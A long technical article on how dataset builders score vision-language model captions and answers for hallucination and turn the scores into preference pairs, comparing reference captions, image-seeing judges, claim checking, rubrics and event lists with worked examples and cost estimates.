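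Zhang and colleagues say that these results "cautiously support" the method, and that is about as far as they go. If two judges make independent mistakes and each picks the better answer with probability a, they agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

An agreement of 70% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 82% for each judge. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because GPT-4V also wrote the captions. If it misread a frame when captioning and misreads it again when scoring, both judges are wrong but agree, so their accuracy could be lower than 82%. The comparison is also flawed because GPT-4V's instructions were to compare each answer with the ground-truth answer, but its listed inputs were only the frames, the question and the model's answer.

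The check also shows that a threshold chosen for one scorer can't simply be reused with another. GPT-4V's average score was 3.5 and ChatGPT's was 2.9, so more answers would pass a threshold of 3 if GPT-4V did the scoring. Results can also shift between versions of the same scorer. On three existing sets of video questions, an earlier version of ChatGPT marked 74.83% of a model's answers correct, while a later version marked 62.65% correct.

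### The image itself

For still images, sending the scorer the original image was affordable even in 2023. *Silkie*, the first report on the VLFeedback dataset, drew its answers from a pool of 12 vision-language models. GPT-4V received the image, the instruction and four answers in one request, and rated each answer's helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics separately from 1 to 5. Putting four answers in one request kept the cost down to about $0.0003 per rating.

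The scorer no longer depends on what a caption mentions. If the market answer mentions the handwritten sign, GPT-4V can look for the sign in the photograph. But when GPT-4V misreads the photograph, it has no text to check its reading against. In the later report on the dataset, Li and colleagues give two examples in which every human annotator disagreed with GPT-4V.

In the first example, the question was whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. One answer said there was no such clock, and the other correctly said it was on the right. GPT-4V missed the clock and scored the false answer 5 for faithfulness and the correct one 1, so the false answer became the chosen answer.

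The other example asked for the main objects in a picture of cattle in a barn. One model replied in a single sentence that they were a cow and a calf. Another wrote a long, rambling description that included tags on the cows' ears, which the annotators said were invented. GPT-4V missed this. It noticed that the long answer wrongly called the picture black and white, but still gave it 3 for faithfulness. The short answer got 1 because GPT-4V did not accept that one of the animals was a calf. With the other ratings included, the long answer won by 4.0 to 2.3.

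About a tenth of the instructions concern biomedical images, where a general-purpose scorer may lack the knowledge to recognise an error. For these, a reference written by a specialist would probably help the scorer more than access to the image alone.

Rating helpfulness and faithfulness separately is meant to keep a useful but false answer from looking faithful. However, *Silkie* reports that the two ratings had similar distributions, and suggests that perceived helpfulness probably influenced the faithfulness ratings. Similar distributions are weak evidence of this, since unrelated ratings can also be distributed similarly. The averages for each model are somewhat stronger evidence, with a correlation of 0.98 between average helpfulness and average faithfulness across the 12 models in the first report. Some correlation is expected, because better models tend to be better at both and a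 false answer is often unhelpful. The ratings are also not interchangeable, since two models trained specifically to hallucinate less scored lower on faithfulness than on helpfulness, while most of the others scored higher on faithfulness.

The two examples suggest that judged faithfulness can also affect the helpfulness rating, but inconsistently. GPT-4V gave the clock answer a 5 for helpfulness despite judging it false, but gave the calf answer a 1 because it judged that the calf was not there. To reduce hallucination, a dataset builder can rank answers by the faithfulness rating alone, but that rating may still reflect a good deal of general approval of the answer.

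The two reports give different figures for how often GPT-4V agreed with people about which answer was better overall. If each comparison counts as one trial, the 95% confidence intervals are as follows.

| Report | Comparisons | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silkie* | 100 | 83.1% | 74.6% to 89.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 200 | 76% | 69.6% to 81.4% |

The interval for the difference of 7.1 percentage points runs from −2.3 to 16.5. It includes zero, so the two results don't conflict. The intervals are probably a little too wide, because each rate averages the verdicts of several annotators. If those verdicts were fully independent, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference, but people who judge the same two answers tend to find the same cases hard. The later figure is safer to plan with because it comes from the larger sample.

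GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models whose answers it scored. It gave its own answers an average of 4.59 for faithfulness, and the next-best model got 3.63. GPT-4V was much stronger than the open models of the time, so it should have scored higher, but these ratings don't show by how much. A model that mistakes a shadow for a dog when writing an answer may well repeat the mistake when scoring it.

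*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) points to the same problem. In its experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received videos with captions by six models and listed the important defects in each caption. It found an average of 1.19 defects in captions from its own family and between 1.64 and 2.48 in those from the other models. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in accuracy, since human corrections suggest that about 30% of Gemini's captions had a factual error, compared with 33% for Kimi K3 and more for some others. But in a smaller test with Kimi K3 as the judge, it also found the fewest defects in its own captions, an average of 0.48 compared with 0.74 for the rest. Both results are hard to explain unless the models are somewhat lenient towards their own kind of mistake.

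Gemini was a poor filter in that study, even with access to the video. The number of defects it listed barely separated the captions that annotators accepted from those they rejected (AUROC 55.8%). A judge may also make little use of an image it is given and rely on how plausible the text sounds.

### The model's own captions of short clips

Dang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynPO*, wanted to avoid relying on a stronger vision model. They argue that small teams may not be able to afford one and that the developers of the strongest models have nothing stronger to use. They observe that a model tends to lose details and hallucinate when it processes a long video all at once, so their method has the same model caption the video in short pieces and uses those captions as the reference for its description of the whole.

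They took more than 10,000 videos and had the model write ten captions for each. To make the captions richer, they asked the model to refine its own drafts, which roughly doubled the time needed. A text-only scorer, Qwen-Plus, then rated each caption on three criteria.

| Criterion | What the scorer receives | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The caption and the model's captions of the short clips | 0 to 5 |
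| Following the prompt, fluency and objectivity | The caption and the prompt | 0 to 5 |
| Self-consistency | All the sampled captions of the video | 0 to 3 |

The caption with the highest total became the chosen one, and the caption with the lowest total the rejected one.

Only 5 of the 13 possible points depend on the clip captions. A caption scoring 3, 5 and 3 gets 11 points and beats one scoring 5, 3 and 2, which gets 10, even though the second caption is more factual. The scorer can judge language without any evidence about the video.

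Dang and colleagues tested what each criterion contributed by measuring the overall quality of the captions selected with and without it. Higher scores are better for the chosen captions, and a wider gap between the chosen and rejected captions means the pairs were more distinct.

| Criteria used | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.26 | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| Without factuality | 2.20 | 1.79 | 0.41 |
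| Without language | 2.17 | 1.60 | 0.57 |
| Without self-consistency | 2.21 | 1.69 | 0.52 |
| Factuality alone | 2.15 | 1.82 | 0.33 |
| Language alone | 2.09 | 1.87 | 0.22 |
| Self-consistency alone | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.48 |

They conclude that factuality matters most for finding good captions, and it does select the best ones when used alone. But removing factuality from the full set of three criteria lowers the quality of the chosen captions by 0.06, less than the 0.09 drop from removing language. Factuality seems to contribute more by identifying bad captions, since the rejected ones improve from 1.62 to 1.79 without it. These are small differences on an overall quality score, so they are only a rough guide to hallucination.

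The factuality prompt includes a warning that the clip captions may be wrong and an instruction to "tolerate some minor deviations". This is more honest than calling a machine-written caption the ground truth, but the scorer has no way to identify which deviations to tolerate. If the whole-video caption says "two customers" and a clip caption says "three", either could be wrong. Tolerating small deviations keeps the scorer from penalizing some true statements that conflict with an incorrect caption, but it also lets some small hallucinations through.

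Short clips should help with details that the model misses because it has too much video to process, but much less with things it can't recognise in a video of any length. If it mistakes a ukulele for a guitar, it will probably do so in the clip, in the full video and in most of the ten samples. The self-consistency score then gives the mistake a high score again. Zheng and colleagues found recurring hallucinations in descriptions of still images, which suggests that this could be common. Splitting the video may also hide facts that span several clips. A woman who appears in three clips could be described as three different women, and the clip captions can't show that an action in the first clip caused something in the last.

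The language criterion lowers the score of captions with subjective content, which may favour vague captions. In one example from *SynPO*, a man dressed as Batman visits a school cafeteria. The original model's caption quoted the on-screen text, which gave cancer awareness as the reason for the visit. After training, the model's caption mentioned only a character "resembling a superhero" and a possible visit "to raise awareness or morale". Dang and colleagues prefer the second caption because it speculates less, but it omits the text that made speculation about the visit's purpose unnecessary. A single example can't show that the scoring caused this omission.

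### Incomplete and wrong references

Any text reference can leave out true details, and a scorer that treats the reference as complete will penalize an answer for including them. *Omni-Captioner* (2025), which is about detailed descriptions of video with sound, lists this as a limitation of its evaluation. When a model mentions something that isn't in the reference, the benchmark can't reliably tell whether the model made it up or the reference left it out.

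An incomplete reference can make the scorer flag many true claims as hallucinations. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 18 of which are true, and the reference covers 70% of the true ones. On average, the scorer can confirm 12.6 claims, and only 2 of the remaining 7.4 are false. If it counts every unconfirmed claim as a hallucination, 73% of the claims it flags are true.

This can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second answer makes 10 claims, and 8 are true but so obvious that the reference mentions them all. The scorer confirms 80% of its claims and only 63% of the first answer's, although the first answer is more accurate, with 90% of its claims true. Training on such pairs teaches a model to say what a typical caption says and leave out fine detail that the builder may have wanted.

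Human-written references can have the same problem. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reviews existing video captions and reports that those by crowdworkers are generally unreliable and much shorter than captions written to a detailed specification. MSR-VTT, an early and widely used dataset, describes each clip of 10 to 30 seconds in one short sentence. A reference like that would omit almost every detail in a long answer.

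A builder could tell the scorer to ignore claims that the reference doesn't mention and penalize only contradictions. The scorer would then stop penalizing true details that the reference leaves out, but it would also let through many invented ones, as in Hu and colleagues' category of generic text. Rewording the instructions can't solve this for a text-only scorer, because only the photograph shows which detail is real, the bicycles or the handwritten sign.

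A reference can also contain errors. If one answer repeats an error and a competing answer describes the scene correctly, the scorer marks the first as correct and the second as false. This can reverse the preference label, whereas an omission in the reference makes a true detail look doubtful. The risk is greatest when the reference and the answers come from the same model, or from models trained on each other's output.

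Ordinary checks against human judgment can miss both failures. In *Devils in Question Relay* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored captions against text references and agreed with human annotators on 89% of pairs for sound and 87% for video. The annotators agreed with one another 93% and 90% of the time. But they worked from the same references as GPT-4.1, so the model's high agreement with them shows that it compares texts much as people do. It does not test whether the references were right. A useful check would have people watch the video and then judge the captions without any reference.

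A builder can use a few hundred captions to test whether a scorer distinguishes correct detail from hallucinated detail. *OACap* (2026) took clean captions of 300 short videos and made edited versions, including one with about 20% more correct detail and one with about 20% hallucinated content. A sound metric should score the first edit above the original and the second below it. The paper's proposed metric moved in the right direction for 97.3% of the videos when the additions were correct and 98.3% when they were hallucinated. Some of the alternatives, including judges based on Qwen models, could not reliably tell the two kinds of addition apart, a weakness that would make a scorer useless for filtering detailed answers.

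### Giving the scorer both

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a reference caption without punishing true details. Its judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, receives the image, the caption to be scored and the reference. It lists the points on which the two captions differ, then checks each point against the image and decides whether the caption is right, the reference is right, both are right or both are wrong. The judge uses the reference only to find points to check. If the caption mentions the handwritten sign and the reference doesn't, the judge looks for the sign in the image and finds it.

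The system uses these judgments as a reward for reinforcement learning, but the same judge could score answers for a preference dataset. An experiment on 160 images with human-written captions tested whether the reference was worth including.

| Average per caption | Image and reference | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations found | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Missing facts found | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Captions with a hallucination (of 160) | 111 | 77 |

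The captions were identical in both conditions, so the judge either missed errors without a reference or reported false ones with one. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels, covering both hallucinations and missing facts, and found 87% correct. If that rate holds for hallucinations alone, about 1.32 of the 1.52 are real, which is still more than the image-only judge found in total. Even a strong scorer that sees the image evidently misses errors when nothing directs it to them.

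The reference also limited the harm from training in a simpler setting, where the judge gave each caption a single score out of ten. Before this training, the captioning model averaged 69.5 on a test of visual details. Its average fell to 67.9 when the judge had the image and a reference, and to 65.8 when the judge had only the image. In both cases, the model learned to write shorter captions that omitted more.

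The scorer misses any error that the caption and the reference share, because the error never appears on the list of differences. This is a concern in *ClaimDiff-RL*, where Gemini-3-Pro-Preview wrote both the references used in training and the captions from which the model first learned to describe images. The model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, and Gemini is also the judge. References from people or an unrelated model would reduce the risk of shared errors.

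### What pipelines use in 2026

Vision-language models can now process video directly, but some builders still give the scorer text. *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* (2026) follows the LLaVA-Hound approach with a better reference. A captioning model writes 20 descriptions for each of 3,781 clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compares them with a detailed expert-constructed caption, without re-examining the clip at this stage. Gemini picks one preferred description and three poor ones, which have the worst errors about the picture, about the sound, and about the timing or the match between the two. The result is 11,341 pairs. Since all three pairs for a clip share the same preferred description, any error in it that the expert caption fails to expose enters the training data three times.

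Two other projects use the reference as the chosen answer and so avoid scoring. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet received each video with its human captions and wrote a longer description. The researchers inspected the results by hand and found that the human captions reduced hallucination. Claude then inserted errors of known types to make worse versions. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) paired expert-verified captions of human movement with deliberately altered copies, making 125,000 pairs. In both projects, the better answer in each pair is known in advance, provided the original is correct and the edit makes it worse. A model trained on these pairs learns to avoid the errors that the designers thought of, which may differ from the ones it makes on its own.

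Showing the scorer the original still image costs little enough that Alqahtani and colleagues could use two inexpensive image-seeing judges on every pair. The video projects instead put much of their effort into the reference. That seems a reasonable use of a limited budget, given how poorly Gemini 3.1 Pro separated good captions from bad ones when it had the video.

| Evidence | Cost | What the scorer can miss or misjudge | Suitable uses |
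|---|---|---|---|
| Caption by a strong model, as in Zhang and colleagues | One captioning pass per video, then cheap text scoring (reported as under $20 for 120,000 answers) | Events between frames, true details missing from the caption, and the caption's own errors | Many answers per video, with questions drawn from the caption |
| Caption by experts, as in *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* | Expert time for every clip, then text scoring | True details that the experts left out | A few thousand clips, especially with sound or complex timing |
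| The image, as in Li and colleagues | $0.004 per prompt with four answers in 2023, and more for video | Anything the scorer misperceives, including mistakes it would make as a writer | Still images and open-ended descriptions without a good reference |
| The model's own clip captions, as in Dang and colleagues | Extra captioning by the same model and text scoring, with no stronger vision model | Repeated recognition errors and facts that span several clips | Long videos on a small budget |
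| Image and reference, as in *ClaimDiff-RL* | A reference for each image and an image-seeing request for each answer | Errors that the answer and the reference share | Long descriptions in which true extra detail is valuable, and audits of a cheaper scorer |

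## Choosing the unit of scoring: whole answer, sentence or single claim

A scorer can give an answer a single number, mark each sentence, or check every claim separately. Finer units show where the errors are, but they can take more model calls, and each has its own way of miscounting. To compare them, take this short description of the market photograph:

> A woman in a green apron stands behind a fruit stall. She is taking a banknote from one of two customers. Several bicycles lean against the wall behind her, and a brown dog lies under the table. The mood is cheerful.

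As before, the photograph shows no banknote or bicycles. The description also leaves out the crates of fruit, the price sign, the scales and one customer's cloth bag. Whether the mood is cheerful is a matter of opinion.

### One score for the whole answer

Suppose a scorer gives this description 3 out of 5. The low mark could be for the two invented details, the missing fruit or the abrupt last sentence. A truthful but clumsy description might also get a 3. In a 200-word answer with 20 claims, a builder who sees only the score can't tell which claim to remove, or whether any of them is false.

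Combining several criteria into one total doesn't solve this, because points for language can make up for false statements, as SynPO's 13-point scale showed. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes averages for a similar reason. One wrong digit in a description of a financial table can make it useless, but hardly changes an average that includes everything the description got right.

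A stricter rule is to fail any answer that contains an error. *NOAH* reports the share of video captions that contain a hallucination, but adds a rate per event because the stricter rule treats a caption with one error the same as a caption with ten. The stricter measure also depends more on the judge. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each evaluated the same set of models, their rankings on this share had a correlation of only about 0.78, while most of the other correlations were above 0.95. One would expect this, because a disagreement over one event can change the verdict on a whole caption.

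Whole-answer scores are still useful for choosing which answers to check. In *Enhancing Large Vision-Language Models with Ultra-Detailed Image Caption Generation*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a captioning model describe 200,000 images and used existing critic models, such as LLaVA-Critic, to give each caption a rough score. They then sent the 70,000 lowest-scoring captions to people for correction. A wrong score at this stage wastes an annotator's time or leaves a bad caption uncorrected, but it does not by itself put a wrong label into the training data.

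### Atomic events

*video-SALMONN 2* scores a caption against a list of events taken from a reference caption.

1. A strong language model, such as GPT-4o, splits the reference caption into atomic events. This happens once per video.
2. GPT-3.5 compares the caption to be scored with this list and picks out the missing, incorrect and added events.
3. The missing rate is the number of missing events divided by the number of events on the reference list. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect and added events divided by the same number.
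4. The total error rate is the sum of the two rates. Of two captions for the same video, the one with the lower total becomes the chosen answer.

With N events on the reference list,

$$\text{total error}=\frac{\text{missing}}{N}+\frac{\text{incorrect}+\text{added}}{N}$$

The same procedure works for a photograph. Suppose the reference for the market scene has eight entries: the woman behind the stall, her green apron, the crates of fruit, the price sign, the scales, the two customers, the cloth bag and the dog. The description misses four of them and adds the banknote and the bicycles. Its missing rate is 50%, its hallucination rate 25% and its total 75%.

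The first sentence alone would also score 75%, because it misses six entries and invents nothing. The rest of the description adds two true entries and two false ones, which cancel out. If the scorer also counted the cheerful mood as an added event, the full description would score worse than its first sentence. The total measures completeness as much as truth. On the 483 test videos in *video-SALMONN 2*, VideoLLaMA 3 had a slightly lower hallucination rate than the paper's own model (11.6% against 12.9%), but a much higher total (56.5% against 22.9%) because it left out so much. A builder who mainly wants to reduce hallucination should look at the omission and hallucination rates separately, or give the hallucination rate more weight.

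A hallucination rate that divides the number of false events in a caption by the number of events in the reference can exceed 100%. If the reference has 10 events and a caption adds 12 false ones, the rate is 120%. *NOAH* instead divides by the number of events in the caption, so its rate can't exceed 100%. But a model can then lower its rate by adding easy true events without removing any false ones, which wouldn't work if the rate were divided by the number of reference events.

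The list of events can contain duplicates, and some entries hold more facts than others. *video-SALMONN 2* gives an example with 13 events from a video about whale sharks. A diver swimming near the shark appears twice, and so does the background music. A caption that leaves out the diver may lose two events, or 15 percentage points. A website's name in the corner of the screen counts as one event. So does a narrator's remark that gives the length, weight and mouth width of a whale shark, although a caption could get any of these three figures wrong. Merging duplicates and splitting such entries by hand is practical for a test set, and the team refined its test lists manually. It is much harder for thousands of training videos.

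Scores can also vary from run to run. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 evaluate each test caption seven times and reported the median in *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning*, an earlier version of the paper. If seven runs found 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9 hallucinations, the median would be 2, while the mean would be 3.3. The median limits the effect of an occasional bad run, but it can't correct a mistake that GPT-3.5 makes in most runs.

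Once a good list exists, a small, inexpensive model seems to be enough to compare a caption with it. When *video-SALMONN 2* replaced GPT-3.5 with the small open model Qwen3-4B to select training pairs, the total error rate after the first round of training was the same, 33.7%, with GPT-3.5 as the tester in both cases. This evidence comes from a single round.

Annotators watched the videos and compared 180 pairs of captions by four models. The resulting Elo ratings put the models in the same order as the metric's total error rates, but only first place was clear. The other three models were within 31 Elo points of each other, and a 31-point gap corresponds to the higher-rated model winning about 54% of the time. The comparison also doesn't show how often the metric gives the better score to the better of two captions by the same model, which is what building preference pairs requires.

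Scoring against a list of events also doesn't measure style. Tang and colleagues found that after several rounds of training on these scores, their model began to produce repetitive and unnatural text, sometimes while its scores stayed high. By the seventh round, 12% of its captions had patterns they considered unnatural. They measured repetition separately, by splitting each caption at punctuation marks and calculating the share of its words in phrases that occurred more than once. This catches exact repeats but not paraphrases.

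The instructions also have to define an event. *NOAH* excludes moods, colours, static backgrounds and object positions from what its judge extracts, because the benchmark is about actions. Under those rules, the judge would flag the banknote but probably ignore the bicycles, which are leaning against a wall. Anyone who reused the prompt for photographs would miss many of the object hallucinations that the filter was supposed to remove.

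### Claims with three labels

Claim checking starts from the answer instead of the reference. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a caption and three reference descriptions, split the caption into factual claims, and gave each claim one of three labels.

- "Supported" means that at least one reference confirms the claim, even in different words.
- "Unsupported" means that a reference contradicts the claim, or that the claim adds an object or attribute which no reference mentions and which should reasonably be visible.
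- "Unverifiable" means that the references do not address the matter, as with mood, intention or artistic style.

The precision formula leaves out the unverifiable claims:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{supported}}{\text{supported}+\text{unsupported}}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the judge extracted about 20 claims from Qwen3.5-4B's caption for a picture of graffiti. The claims it marked as supported included that the artwork was graffiti on a wall and that the central figure was the Monopoly Man. It marked the claim that there was a vertical wooden beam on the left as unsupported, and the claim that the work resembled 1980s graffiti as unverifiable. The caption's precision was 0.85.

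The market description has seven claims. The woman behind the stall, her green apron, the two customers and the dog are supported, if the reference mentions them. The banknote and the bicycles are unsupported, and the cheerful mood is unverifiable. Excluding the unverifiable claim, precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the scorer had to label every claim true or false, precision would be 57% with the mood labeled false and 71% with it labeled true. Remarks about mood, intention and style are common in long descriptions, so a scorer with only two labels could rank answers by how many such remarks they contain.

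The third label also lets a model add any number of remarks about atmosphere without lowering its precision, and Hu and colleagues found that models already tend to end captions this way. A filter should therefore count unverifiable claims separately, and perhaps reject answers that have too many. It also needs a rule for answers with no checkable claims, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

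Even with this label, the judge can mark true details as hallucinations when the references leave them out. The wooden beam may have been real, because the judge can't see the image and has to guess what its references would have mentioned when it applies the phrase "should reasonably be visible".

The same answer can get a considerably different score depending on how the judge splits it into claims. "A brown dog lies under the table" could be one claim or four (there is a dog, it is brown, it is lying down, and it is under the table). Counting it as four would raise the description's precision from 67% to 78%. If the judge instead left the dog as one claim but split the bicycles into three (there are bicycles, there are several, and they lean against the wall), precision would fall to 50%. A model can also raise its precision by stating the same true fact twice.

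The DatologyAI team checked 200 responses by hand and found that the judge rarely split claims too finely and invented a claim only about once. A builder using another judge should repeat the check. It would also help to tell the judge to merge duplicate claims and to treat an object and its attributes consistently.

Even with consistent splitting, precision moves in large steps. In a caption with 13 claims, changing one verdict moves it by about 8 percentage points, so a strict cut-off can reject an answer because of one or two doubtful verdicts. The DatologyAI team found that, depending on the model, 95 to 99% of captions passed a cut-off of 0.5, but only 37 to 66% passed at 0.85.

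### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of requirements written for one image. Wei and colleagues produced 10,718 requirements for 1,038 images, or about ten per image. Three strong models first described each image, then ranked and rewrote each other's descriptions for up to two rounds. The team discarded images on which the models could not agree, and people verified the remaining descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro then turned each description into two sets of requirements, which people refined. The "Must-Right" set covers essential facts, and the "Easy-Wrong" set covers details that a range of models had missed or got wrong.

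A text-only judge, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether a caption meets each requirement. The score is

$$S=G\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i$$

where G is 1 if the caption meets every Must-Right requirement and 0 otherwise, k is the number of Easy-Wrong requirements, and each e is 1 if the caption meets that requirement and 0 if it does not. A single failure on an essential fact therefore reduces the whole score to zero.

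For the market photograph, the Must-Right requirements might be that a woman stands behind a fruit stall and that there are two customers. The Easy-Wrong requirements might be that the apron is green, the dog is under the table, a sign shows the price of the oranges, and the customers are waiting, not paying. The description meets both Must-Right requirements and two of the four Easy-Wrong ones, so it scores 0.5. If the builder had also made the oranges and lemons a Must-Right requirement, the description would score zero.

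Deleting the bicycles from the description would not change either score, because no requirement mentions them. This is a serious limitation for a hallucination filter, since a rubric catches the errors its designers expected and a new model may make different ones. Basing the Easy-Wrong requirements on real mistakes helps, but it can't cover everything a model might invent.

The gate also produces many zeros. If a model gets each essential fact right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will meet four requirements in only 66% of captions. The 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 12.6% on the benchmark and Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 8.4%, so most of their captions probably scored zero. That may be appropriate for comparing models, but someone building preference data can't rank two answers that both score zero. They could use the gate only to decide whether an answer is good enough to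 be chosen, and rank answers by the share of all requirements they meet.

Wei and colleagues tested whether longer captions got higher scores. The correlation between length and score was −0.079 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (not statistically significant) and 0.172 for Kimi K2.6 (significant). They conclude that the benchmark effectively separates length from quality. Length explains little of the variation in scores, about 3% even for Kimi K2.6. But these correlations compare captions of different images, and crowded images may lead to both longer captions and lower scores, which would hide a benefit from length. Some benefit is probably there, because captions gain credit on many requirements by mentioning a detail. Comparing short and long captions of the same image would be a better test.

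They also compared two judges on captions by three models. GPT-OSS-120B gave scores about 6% lower than GPT-5.5, but both judges ranked the models in the same order. This was an easy test because the models' benchmark scores were far apart, at about 70, 52 and 36. Two answers sampled from one model would usually be much closer in quality. The difference in strictness is another reason not to reuse one judge's cut-off with a different judge.

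### Sentences and segments

Sentences are the easiest units to find because the answer is already divided into them. In the market description, the first sentence is true, the second and third contain invented details, and the fourth has nothing to check, so half the sentences count as false. But the second sentence also mentions the two customers and the third mentions the dog, so deleting both sentences would remove true details. A scorer can avoid this by marking only the false words, called a segment, as the human annotators for RLHF-V did when they rewrote only the wrong passages.

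Zeng and colleagues use a unit between a sentence and a claim. Their splitter rewrites a caption as sentences that each describe a particular object and make sense alone. "She is taking a banknote" would become something like "The woman behind the fruit stall is taking a banknote from a customer". Without this step, a critic given only the original sentence might be unable to identify "she".

They trained the critic on the 70,000 captions that people had corrected.

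1. GPT-4o received the original and corrected versions of a caption, along with a note of which was correct, and summarized the errors.
2. GPT-4o split the caption into self-contained sentences.
3. GPT-4o received the image, one of the sentences and the summary of errors. It listed the details to check, compared each with the image, and wrote a conclusion.
4. The team used about 120,000 of these evaluations to train Qwen2-VL-7B as the critic.

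GPT-4o writes the training examples using the summary of errors, which draws on the human corrections, but the finished critic has to find errors from the image alone. If the annotators overlooked an error, the critic may therefore have learned to accept a false sentence.

In one example, the system split a caption of a classroom into 11 sentences, and the critic objected to four. It noted that one girl's clothes were orange, not yellow, and that her umbrella was in her left hand, not her right. Another girl was holding a pen, not a lollipop. A board read "MEMO", not "MENO", and the clock was not clear enough to read. A true-or-false label for each sentence would have counted one error in the sentence about the girl with the umbrella, although it contained two. The written comments let another model correct both errors and keep the correct detail that she was holding an umbrella.

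The same example shows that a splitter can miss claims. The original caption mentions a cabinet of stationery and art supplies, but none of the 11 sentences does, so the critic could not check it. A simple safeguard is to search the original answer for words that appear in no unit.

The evidence that the critic improves captions is weak. Human inspectors judged whether captions of 411 images were at least as good as a reference on hallucination. Training the captioning model with DPO on the corrected pairs, plus two additional losses, raised the share that met this standard from 63.5% to 71.3%. Adding the critic and the rewriting step raised it to 73.0%, a difference of about seven images, which could easily be chance. Completeness rose from 64.8% to 68.6%, while text quality fell slightly.

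Checking sentences separately also misses errors that involve more than one sentence. One sentence can correctly say that a customer arrives and another that the customer pays, but the caption may give these events in the wrong order. A caption might also describe the same person twice as if there were two people. A final pass over the whole answer can look for such errors, and for video it should check the order of events.

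*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) asks a model to explain the error in a sentence and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. For the market description, the model would explain that there are no bicycles and draw the box around the wall. A person could then check the verdict without searching the whole photograph. The dataset has 35,249 human-annotated sentences for training and 5,606 for testing. At about $0.30 per sentence, the annotation would have cost around $12,000.

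Current models are poor at finding the location. Gao and colleagues divide the area shared by the predicted and human boxes by the total area they cover, and count a prediction as correct if the result reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5 was correct 17.4% of the time and Qwen3-VL-30B 22.8%. The test is fairly strict, since a box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5. The correct place may also be unclear when the object doesn't exist, and two people might well draw different boxes for the missing bicycles.

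GPT-5's explanations were better, averaging 70 out of 100, but GPT-5 also graded them, so the score may be too generous. Training on the human labels raised a model's accuracy at locating errors from 12.1% to 30.2%, but its explanation score rose only from 54 to 58. For now, a box is more useful for guiding a human reviewer than for discarding an answer automatically.

### Calls and suitable uses

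The table estimates the number of calls for a job the size of Zhang and colleagues' video project, with 120,000 answers to 20,000 prompts. It assumes each prompt has its own image or video.

| Unit | Model calls | Result for the market description | Typical failures | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 120,000 | A single number, such as 3 out of 5 | Mixes accuracy with style and hides the false claim | Choosing which answers to examine more closely |
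| Atomic events | 20,000 to split the references and 120,000 to score, or 840,000 with seven runs | 50% missing, 25% hallucinated | Duplicate events, uneven events and true details missing from the list | Video with full captions, when omissions matter too |
| Claims with three labels | 120,000 | 67% precision | Over-splitting, repeated claims and free use of vague remarks | Long answers, when false details matter most |
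| Rubrics | 120,000 if the judge checks a whole rubric at once, or about 1.2 million if it checks each requirement separately, plus the cost of writing them | 0.5, or 0 with a stricter gate | Unexpected inventions and many tied scores | Repeated tests on a fixed set of images |
| Sentences with a trained critic | 120,000 to split and about 900,000 to check, plus 120,000 to rewrite | 2 of 4 original sentences false | Lost context, missed claims and true details in rejected sentences | Correcting answers instead of discarding them |

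The figure for sentence scoring uses Zeng and colleagues' estimate of seven or eight critic calls per caption. Their critic has only 7 billion parameters, so each call takes little compute. DatologyAI's judge splits a caption into claims and labels them in one response, so claim checking needs no more calls than whole-answer scoring, although the response is much longer than a single number. *NOAH* uses two calls per caption, one for hallucinations and one for omissions, and its 18,000 calls cost about $240 with GPT-4o or $20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those rates, scoring 120,000 answers would cost about $3,200 with GPT-4o or $270 with Gemini. For most filters, $270 is low enough that cost alone is a weak reason to score only whole answers.

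## Turning scores into preference pairs

After scoring the answers, the dataset builder has to decide which ones to pair, which pairs to discard and how to handle pairs that look doubtful. Different rules can produce opposite labels from the same scores.

Suppose a reference correctly lists all 20 events in a video, and a model writes three captions. Caption A contains 8 correct events and no invented ones, caption B contains 14 correct and 2 invented, and caption C contains 17 correct and 5 invented.

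| | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing events | 12 | 6 | 3 | C |
| Invented events | 0 | 2 | 5 | A |
| Missing plus invented, divided by 20 | 60% | 40% | 40% | B and C tie |
| Precision | 100% | 87.5% | 77% | A |
| F1 | 57% | 78% | 81% | C |

F1 is a common way to combine precision and coverage. Here it is twice the number of correct events, divided by the number of events in the caption plus the number in the reference.

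A filter that looks only at hallucination picks caption A, which leaves out more than half of the video. An empty caption would score just as well. Training on many such pairs teaches the model to say less, because making fewer statements is the safest way to avoid false ones. Selecting by F1 instead picks the caption with the most hallucinations.

Adding the counts of missing and invented events gives B and C the same score, so a rule that requires a minimum margin drops that pair. C has three more true events and three more false ones than B, but they tie because the sum treats an invention and an omission as equally bad. If an invention counts w times as much as an omission, the penalties are 12 for A, 6 + 2w for B and 3 + 5w for C. C is best if w is below 1, B if it is between 1 and 3, and A if it is above 3. With w = 2, the penalties are 12, 10 and 13, so B beats C by 3 points. Someone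 who wants fewer inventions but not much shorter captions could reasonably start with w = 2.

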